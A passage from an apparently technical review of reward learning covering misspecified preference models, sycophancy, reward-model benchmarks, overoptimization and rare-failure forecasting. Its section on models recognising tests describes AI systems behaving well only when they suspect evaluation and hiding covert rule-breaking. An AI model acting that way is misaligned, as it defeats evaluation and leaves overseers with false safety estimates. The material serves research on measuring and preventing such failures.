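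But the developer usually needs more than a single ranking. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study rewards inferred from people's behaviour and determine which false assumptions about that behaviour are harmless. They start from a model of behaviour that would recover an acceptable reward if it were correct, and assume that people never do anything the model rules out. An error in the model is then harmless if and only if people always behave as the model would predict for a reward equivalent to their true one.

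An engineer, for example, might choose among three tools with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The developer assumes that she picks each tool with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to several options. If she is twice as erratic, so that the probability is proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/2}$, her choices match what the developer's model predicts for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. These rewards rank every policy in the same order as the true ones, so the developer's mistake is harmless.

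Now suppose she is as careful as the developer assumes, but the third tool is at the bottom of a long menu, so she picks it only as often as she would if its reward were −1. The developer infers rewards of 2, 1 and −1. The first tool still looks best, so the mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best tool. But a coin flip between the first and third tools is really worth 1, the same as the second tool, and the developer values it at 0.5. Someone who has to weigh risks would therefore wrongly conclude that the second tool is better than the coin flip.

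Skalse and Abate therefore use two definitions of equivalence. Two reward functions are equivalent in the looser sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stricter sense if they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards for a sequence of decisions are equivalent in the stricter sense only if they differ by harmless changes. These changes are multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a bonus when the agent enters a situation and subtracting it when the agent leaves, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing their average.

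### When a small misreading is expensive

Under these definitions, a reward is either equivalent to the true one or not, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces equivalence with a distance that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. It concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function".

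A large distance between the inferred reward and the true one can mean very little regret. For example, someone who chooses between options worth 0.01 and 0 might pick the better one 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias reduces this to 49.75%, the developer infers that the worse option is better. The distance is then 1, the largest possible, because it is measured after rescaling both rewards. But a developer who acts on the inferred reward loses only 0.01.

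A mild misreading can also cause large regret when the developer infers how bad an outcome is from choices that are nearly certain. Suppose a coding agent can leave a bug alone, which is worth 0, or try a fix that works 90% of the time. A working fix is worth 1, and a failed one deletes the customer's data, which is worth −50. On average, trying the fix is worth −4.1.

If annotators pick at random in 1% of comparisons, they choose the deleted data over the untouched bug 0.5% of the time. A developer who treats these choices as real preferences infers a reward of ln(0.5/99.5), or −5.3, for deleting the data. The fix then seems worth +0.36, so the agent tries it. The model's error in each win rate was at most half a percentage point, but the regret is 4.1. Without the random choices, almost nobody would have picked the deleted data, and the fitted penalty would have kept growing with more comparisons.

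### A reward that contradicts the preferences behind it

False assumptions can also reverse what a fitted reward favors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines prompts in which a user states a false belief, and some answers agree with the user while others correct them. Lightly optimizing a policy with a KL penalty makes it agree more often if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by its probability under the reference policy.

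The developer might hope to predict this from the annotators' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a win rate of $p$, equal the reward gap between the two answers. The average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer can be called the annotators' tilt toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the model holds, this tilt equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answer.

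Even then, a simple win rate can mislead. If 80% of agreeing answers have a reward of 1, the other 20% have −5, and correcting answers have 0, then agreeing answers win 59% of the mixed comparisons. But their average reward is −0.2, which is lower than the correcting answers' 0.

When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the tilt and the fitted reward can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues show this with four answers, a, b, c and d. Annotators' preferences among b, c and d form a cycle: they choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time and c over b 64% of the time. Answer a loses to all three, winning 49% of the time against b, 41% against c and 13% against d. The table also gives each answer's win rate against a random answer from the reference policy, counting a comparison with itself as a tie.

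| Answer | Agrees with the user | Share of reference policy | Win rate against a random answer | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 10% | 43.2% | −0.27 |
| b | yes | 50% | 50.6% | 0.02 |
| c | no | 30% | 53.6% | 0.15 |
| d | no | 10% | 43.1% | −0.28 |

The annotators' tilt is 0.32 in favor of agreement. This comes almost entirely from b's 98% win rate over d (log-odds of 3.9). In the other three mixed pairs, the correcting answer wins more often. The fitted rewards can't reproduce the cycle, and the best fit gives b only a 58% win rate over d. The average fitted reward for agreeing answers is 0.07 *below* that for correcting ones.

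In this case the error works against flattery, but the mathematics is the same whichever answers agree. If c and d were the agreeing answers, annotators would favor correction by 0.32, but the fitted reward would be 0.07 higher for agreement. A KL-penalized policy with $\beta=0.1$ would then raise the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 67%.

Further optimization leads toward the highest-scoring policy, which always gives answer c even though people prefer d to c 94% of the time.

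Shapira and colleagues also prove when the sign is safe. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the actual and fitted win rates in mixed pairs, and suppose that all these rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The fitted reward favors agreement whenever

$$\text{tilt}\;>\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If win rates stay between 10% and 90% and the tilt is 0.5, the fitted rates must be within 4.5 percentage points of the actual ones on average, which a developer can check. In the four-answer example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the tilt would have to exceed 8.8, which is impossible when no win rate is above 98%. The condition gives no assurance when choices are nearly certain, as in the example of the deleted data.

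Developers can correct the reward directly only if they can reliably detect which answers agree. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. With c and d as the agreeing answers and $\beta=0.1$, subtracting 0.11 from their scores brings their share back from 67% to 40%.

Real reward models often favor answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues added a user's belief or challenge to each of several thousand prompts, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ selection then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, since separate instructions produced the two kinds of answer.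 The experiment also doesn't show that violations of the Bradley–Terry model caused the bias, because annotators who fit that model but like agreement would produce the same bias.

### Measuring what no score can fit

The problem in the four-answer example comes from a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a way to measure how much cycles worsen the fit. It starts with excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts pooled choices than someone who knew every win rate. It then splits this loss exactly into two parts. "Embedding loss" comes from answers that the network's features don't distinguish, and "agreement cost" comes from preferences that no scores could reproduce given those features.

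In the simplest example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. This would happen if a third of annotators ranked the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.08, whereas any set of scores would make them add up to 0.

If the features don't distinguish A from C, the best reward model predicts 50% for every pair. Its excess loss is 0.057 per comparison between different answers, all of it embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three answers, the best model still predicts 50% for every pair and has the same excess loss, but all of it is agreement cost.

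Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features involve a tradeoff and can make a reward model worse overall. Their example doesn't show that the model gets worse overall, since the total stays the same. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, adding features can't raise the total, because the reward model could ignore them. In their experiments, which used simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Something other than the preferences themselves, such as imperfect fitting, probably explains this.

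Their lower bound on agreement cost is more useful, because a developer can estimate it from labels. It multiplies the square of each cycle's sum by a weight that is smaller for lopsided pairs, averages over random triples of answers and divides by 18. It applies to reward models whose predictions are no more lopsided than the pooled choices. In the example it gives 0.012, while the true value is 0.038 when the averages include an answer drawn against itself. Bounds in this literature are rarely within a factor of about three of the true value.

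Excess loss measures how well the model predicts choices, not how much reward the policy loses. In a perfectly balanced cycle, there is no best answer to measure regret against.

### A claim that any violation is disastrous

Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between the actual win rates and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims that the number of comparisons needed to rank $n$ items jumps from about $n\log n$ to about $n^2/\gamma^2$ as soon as $\gamma$ is above zero.

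The proof doesn't establish this, because the appendix derives a requirement of $\log n/(4\gamma^2)$ comparisons and then treats it as if it were of order $n^2/\gamma^2$. For 500 items and a $\gamma$ of 0.08, the first formula gives about 240 comparisons and the second about 39 million. The main text also places the jump at zero, but the appendix places it at a positive threshold.

The claimed formula is implausible because it requires fewer comparisons as the violation gets worse. Guo estimates $\gamma$ from how often annotators disagree, but the Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement. A developer shouldn't use this result to decide how much data to buy.

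### Results that need less than Bradley–Terry

Some uses of a reward model require only that it rank answers correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton made this point in 2024 in *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, where they call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks answers as the true reward does, whatever numbers it assigns. Best-of-$n$ selection, for example, returns the same answer whether three candidates score 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer will win a comparison, as an alternative to Bradley–Terry fitting.

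Some violations are harmless because they don't change the ranking of answers. Suppose annotators behave as if the answer shown first had a bonus of 2. If the developer randomizes the order in which answers are shown, an answer that is better by 1 wins 61% of the time instead of 73%. The inferred gap shrinks from 1 to 0.45, but the better answer still wins more often, so it still ranks higher.

Knowing the order of the candidates' scores isn't enough when the size of the gaps between them matters. If the reference policy gives the three candidates equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the KL-penalized policy picks the top one 67% of the time when the scores are 0, 1 and 2, but almost always when they are 0, 1 and 10. An agent deciding whether to risk a customer's data also has to know how bad losing it would be.

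If preferences form a cycle, there is no true order for the reward to match, but the Bradley–Terry fit still has a clear meaning. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the fit ranks answers by Borda count, which here means by average win rate against the other answers in the data. The four answers in the table, for example, have the same order by fitted reward as by average win rate.

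Such a ranking depends on which answers each answer is compared with. If the reference policy gave answer c 10% of the time and d 30%, b would move from second place to first, even though no annotator had changed their mind. A developer could therefore change the ranking by adding a feedback source that compares different kinds of answers, even if the new judgments are perfectly accurate.

General preference models avoid the problem by directly estimating the probability that people prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a single score. This lets them represent cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2024) uses such a model to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the four answers, that policy gives b 42% of the time, c 45% and d 13%. By contrast, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses to d 94% of the time.

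The drawback is that the developer needs broader data. Recorded comparisons that cover only one good policy are not enough, because Huang and colleagues' impossibility result for arbitrary preferences applies here.

### What a developer can measure first

Developers can measure several of these violations cheaply before training. They can show annotators the same pairs in both orders to find order effects, and include comparisons with an obvious answer to estimate how often annotators choose carelessly. With 1,000 such comparisons, an error rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Developers can also fit separate reward models to different groups of annotators, or reword the instructions for a random half of them.

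Testing for cycles requires repeated judgments of the same pairs of answers, so a dataset with one judgment per pair isn't enough. If 100 people judge each pair in a triple and win rates are near two-thirds, the sum of log-odds around the cycle has a standard error of about 0.37. A sum of 2.08 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a sum of 0.5 could easily do so. Squaring noisy sums also makes cycles look worse than they are, so the developer should subtract the amount expected from chance.

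These checks don't cover other violations. The developer couldn't learn from any practical number of comparisons whether deleting a customer's data has a reward of −20 or −50, because people would almost never choose it in either case. The developer has to set that penalty another way or forbid the action.

Measurements on the reference policy's answers can also become outdated. Dong and colleagues show that if high-scoring answers form cycles more often than other answers do, cycles become more common as optimization shifts output toward high-scoring answers.

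## Whether test results survive optimization and use

Tests can replace bounds only if their results still hold after training changes the policy and real users replace the testers. A developer who checks a reward model on recorded answers learns how well it scores those answers, but optimization will produce different ones. Testing the finished policy avoids this problem, but a test covers thousands of prompts and users may send billions. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently once deployed.

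### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The easiest way to test a reward model is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts whose good and bad answers are already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model scores one acceptable answer and three bad ones, and it passes if the acceptable answer gets the highest score, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

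Malik and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. A fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding and other areas, and 113 reward models each picked the best one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

This is a favorable case because a reward model's task in best-of-16 selection is almost the same as in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

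| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Deliberately bad, with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different base model or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score left the policy at 54.5, almost where it had started, while one that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark score and final policy score is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to identify a broken reward model, but not to choose among good ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring model to their own base model instead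 of using the top-scoring model.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people vote on policies trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each chose between answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of choices. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy in predicting human preferences had a correlation of 0.77 with its policy's performance in the votes. Scores on the original RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, were negatively correlated with performance.

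With only nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose this metric after comparing many, which tends to exaggerate the best result. The differences between policies were small too. People would prefer the best of the nine to the worst about 56% of the time, and four policies, including one trained with the largest reward model, scored slightly below the model they started from.

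The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompts instead of its average. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training.

Later results are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. As in many such experiments, they used another reward model as the "true reward". The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. It stayed below 0.4 even when they changed the accuracy measure to ignore errors that their theory predicts are harmless.

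*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The judges' scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with the first judge kept improving, while a policy trained with the second collapsed, even though its reward kept rising. Lai and colleagues found that the second judge more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting answer because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first judge. This could plausibly explain the collapse, but the judges differ in other ways, and Lai and colleagues used another AI model to write the reference reasons and decide whether the judges' reasons matched them.

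*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly concludes that RewardBench scores are useful but don't always predict results after training, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, claims a much higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, for both best-of-$n$ selection and PPO. Better benchmarks may therefore solve part of the problem.

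A regret bound would not have ranked these reward models any better. The bounds are vacuous for networks of this size, and they depend on quantities such as the number of comparisons and the size of the network, which can be the same for a good reward model and a bad one. But the theory predicts that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers may not carry over to the policy's own answers, because a coverage coefficient is always defined for a particular policy. The poor results in the last row of the table are consistent with this prediction.

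### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail when it ranks answers correctly but gives them scores that are too similar. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem for policy gradient methods, which include PPO. These methods sample answers from the policy and make those that score above average more probable. If all the likely answers score about the same, each training step changes the policy very little.

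Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are 100% accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues call this the reward variance and prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

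$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}[\hat r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of training. The limit holds whether one measures the reward model's score or the true reward. In the example, the second reward model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its limit on training time is about 12 times higher.

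Multiplying every score by 40 would fix this example. But a reward model may use most of its range on answers that the policy almost never gives, such as gibberish, and give all the plausible ones similar scores. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing variances.

In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve a policy than one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The inaccurate model can succeed by scoring one excellent answer far above the rest. The order of the other answers then hardly matters, because the policy soon stops giving them.

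The main experiment compared six reward models for training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. Five were ordinary reward models that correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The sixth was the true reward with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order, so it was 100% accurate but had the lowest variance. True reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

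These correlations come from six reward models, and the artificial one is largely responsible for the negative figure. The experiments used reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. The advantage of high variance is temporary. When training continued, true reward leveled off sooner for policies trained on the ordinary reward models than for those trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. Developers therefore have more reason to prioritize variance in short training runs and accuracy in longer ones.

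Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's score the most in every case, but the model was too inaccurate for true reward to rise with it.

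Shang and colleagues show that some reward model errors speed up learning. In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out giving the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training first reinforces the mediocre answer, and the policy can keep giving it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer directly. The same error would lower the reward model's score on an accuracy benchmark.

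The same thing can happen in real training. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When they gave half the reward for satisfying one constraint, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. It learned both when they rewarded only fully correct answers. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

The regret bounds discussed earlier would not have revealed slow learning, because they assume that training finds the policy the theorem describes, however long that takes. The theorem of Razin and colleagues is more useful here. It contains unspecified constants and can't predict an actual training time, but it points to a quantity the developer can measure before training by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt.

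### Where the curves turn down

Overoptimization is the clearest way for a good test result to become outdated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward because asking people about every policy would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from the reference policy.

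With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ mostly determines how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so a developer who knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could calculate when to stop optimizing.

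The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate before training reaches the peak in true reward. Suppose $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$ in the reinforcement learning formula, which puts the peak at a KL divergence of 55. Early in training, the developer measures gains in true reward of 4.61 at a divergence of 4 and 5.70 at a divergence of 9. The reinforcement learning formula fits both points and gives the correct peak, but the best-of-$n$ formula also fits both points exactly and puts the peak at 15. Even with the right formula, measuring the second gain 0.2 too low would move the predicted peak to 28, and measuring it 0.2 too high would move it to 135.

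Existing data don't always show which formula to use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$, the same general shape as the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

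Missing the peak by a moderate amount makes little difference because the curve is flat near its top. In the example, stopping at a divergence of 100 instead of 55 loses only 6% of the greatest possible gain. At 400, however, almost all of the gain is gone.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and studied how the peak depends on the amount of feedback. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it for best-of-$N$ selection with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached.

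They also prove an upper limit. Suppose the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on $M$ because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, under the independence assumption, give no information about any others. The developer can at best pick the best relevant answer from those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1, the gain is at most 5.4 standard deviations with a million comparisons and at most 6.2 with a hundred million.

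In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the two curves fit almost equally well. Both fit far better than a straight line in $M$, which explained 57%. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

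Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow like $\ln(pM)$. A developer can use this rule to adjust a limit that already works when more data arrive, but not to set the first limit. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, $\ln(1+2pM)$ is 13.3 if $p$ is 1 and 6.4 if $p$ is 0.001. Best-of-$N$ selection reaches those divergences when $N$ is about 1.6 million and 1,600, respectively. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, because it is a simplified stand-in for how well feedback on some prompts generalizes to others.

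The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls after its peak. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy score equals the expected true reward given the data. Raising that score raises true reward by the same amount on average, so true reward levels off but never declines. Real proxies don't match the expected true reward exactly. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by measuring the gold reward at many values of $N$.

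This theorem's bound is far tighter than most bounds on reward learning. For best-of-16 selection, the KL term limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect reward model with normally distributed scores achieves 1.77. But the theorem bounds the policy's improvement, and a developer deciding whether to release the policy needs to know how much worse it could be.

Averages can also hide failures that become more common during optimization. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robot policies trained with a reward model that evaluates images. During training, the robots succeeded more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. Records of the simulator's state confirmed both trends independently of the reward model. A developer who waited for average success to fall would have kept training. The reward model's overall accuracy also hid its poor performance on the cases that optimization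 made more frequent.

The curves therefore don't provide a safe stopping point in advance. They are more useful for planning when to test. A developer who expects a peak between 15 and 135 can test the policy at several points in that range, measuring both average quality and the failures that matter most. Conservative methods can limit the damage if the developer stops too late.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

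Suppose a policy fails catastrophically once in 10 million uses. A test of 3,000 cases has a 0.03% chance of including such a failure, but a billion uses would produce about 100. As calculated earlier, finding no failures in the test would only put the failure rate below about 0.1%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same number of prompts by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific output, the developer can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and so detect a risk of one in a billion without sampling a billion answers.

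They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts using extreme-value theory, which statisticians also use to predict floods larger than any on record. For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the tenth riskiest $10^{-9}$. Going from the tenth riskiest to the riskiest, a tenfold change in rarity, reduces the exponent from 9 to 6, or by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces it by another third:

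| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A model that looks very safe on 1,000 prompts could therefore misbehave quite easily on the worst of a million.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours like helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had evaluated. In one set of misuse forecasts, from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a developer whose limit is one in a million can't rely on a forecast of one in two million with that margin of error. In the table's example, if the tenth riskiest prompt had a probability of $10^{-8}$ instead of $10^{-9}$, the last row would be about 1 in 340, and with $10^{-10}$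 it would be 1 in 20.

The forecasts also assume that the test prompts resemble those users will send. If all the dangerous requests are in a language the test omits, the riskiest test prompts provide no information about them. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. They list uncertainty estimates and checks on the extrapolation as future improvements. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would reveal a rising risk before the first failure and is less sensitive to changes in what users ask.

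A formal bound with no assumption about the tail would not have done better. Two policies can behave identically on 99.9999% of prompts and differ completely on the rest, so no method can reliably tell them apart from 3,000 random prompts. Jones and colleagues can learn more from a sample because they assume that risk rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. The cap on probability ratios avoids that assumption, but it still requires measuring a rare event, now under the reference policy.

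### Models that recognize tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and never breaks a certain rule in those, but breaks it in 1% of the remaining tests and 1% of real tasks. It would then break the rule in 0.1% of all tests, so the developer would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. Running more tests would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

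Models could already recognize many tests in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given one transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. These figures measure different things, and newer models have since replaced the ones studied. The 13% figure probably understates awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

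There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model more often reasoned that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

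Optimization can unintentionally make this worse. If graders penalize bad behaviour only in situations that look like tests, a policy can earn the full reward by behaving well either everywhere or only in those situations. The feedback doesn't distinguish between the two, and the theory explains why more feedback of the same kind would not help. This is the same identifiability failure that occurs when annotators see only a coding agent's report.

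But no regret bound would have given the developer a better estimate of the risk. The bounds assume that prompts in training and deployment come from the same distribution, and evaluation awareness causes harm when the two distributions differ in a way the model can detect. Formally, this is a coverage problem, but the developer can't calculate the coverage coefficient without knowing which details let the model recognize a test.

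The developer can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations, and can compare the results with a sample of the model's actual work after release. If a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of test cases but in 1% of audited tasks, the tests were misleading, whatever the reason. An audit of 3,000 tasks would be enough to detect a gap that large, because it would find about 30 violations instead of the expected three. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses is as hard to detect in an audit as in a test.

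## A worked decision: adding brain signals to human comparisons

An audit can show that a feedback source has done harm, but only after release. The developer with a million human comparisons has to decide before release whether to add brain signals. The decision depends mostly on what the signals measure and how often a decoder misreads them.

### Error-related potentials

When people notice a mistake, their own or someone else's, the electrical activity at their scalp shows a characteristic change called an error-related potential (ErrP). Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response is automatic, so a person watching a robot or reading an answer can react to a mistake without pressing a button.

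EEG picks up many signals besides the ErrP. One is the P300, a large peak about 300 milliseconds after an event, which researchers link to surprise and attention. The peak is larger for rarer events, and it falls in the same period as the ErrP's positive peak. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes ErrPs as a response to an "incongruent (or erroneous)" stimulus. A decoder trained to find ErrPs may therefore be partly detecting that something was unexpected.

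### Decoding a single reaction

The ErrP curve that Poole and Lee print is an average over 185 events, but each feedback label has to come from a single event. Accuracy on single events varies widely. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* reports a balanced accuracy of 97.5% for eight people. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of errors detected and the share of correct events recognized, so guessing gives 50%.) In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, the figure for people interacting with a real robot was 90%, with individuals ranging from 73% to 98%. But *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports only 55% to 75% for people who watched a simulated robot navigate around obstacles. Reading a chatbot's answers is more like watching a robot than interacting with one.

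Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface(BCI) Based on Error-Related Potentials* reports an average accuracy of 96.67% for a decoder that detected only 69.31% of the errors. For one participant, the decoder was 97.74% accurate but detected no errors.

The decoder also has to find the right moment in the EEG. In *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System*, accuracy was 82% on recordings already cut at the right moments. When the decoder had to find errors in continuous EEG, it classified only 32% of them correctly. Written answers lack the clear starting time of a robot's move, since a mistake could be anywhere in the text and the reader might notice it two sentences later.

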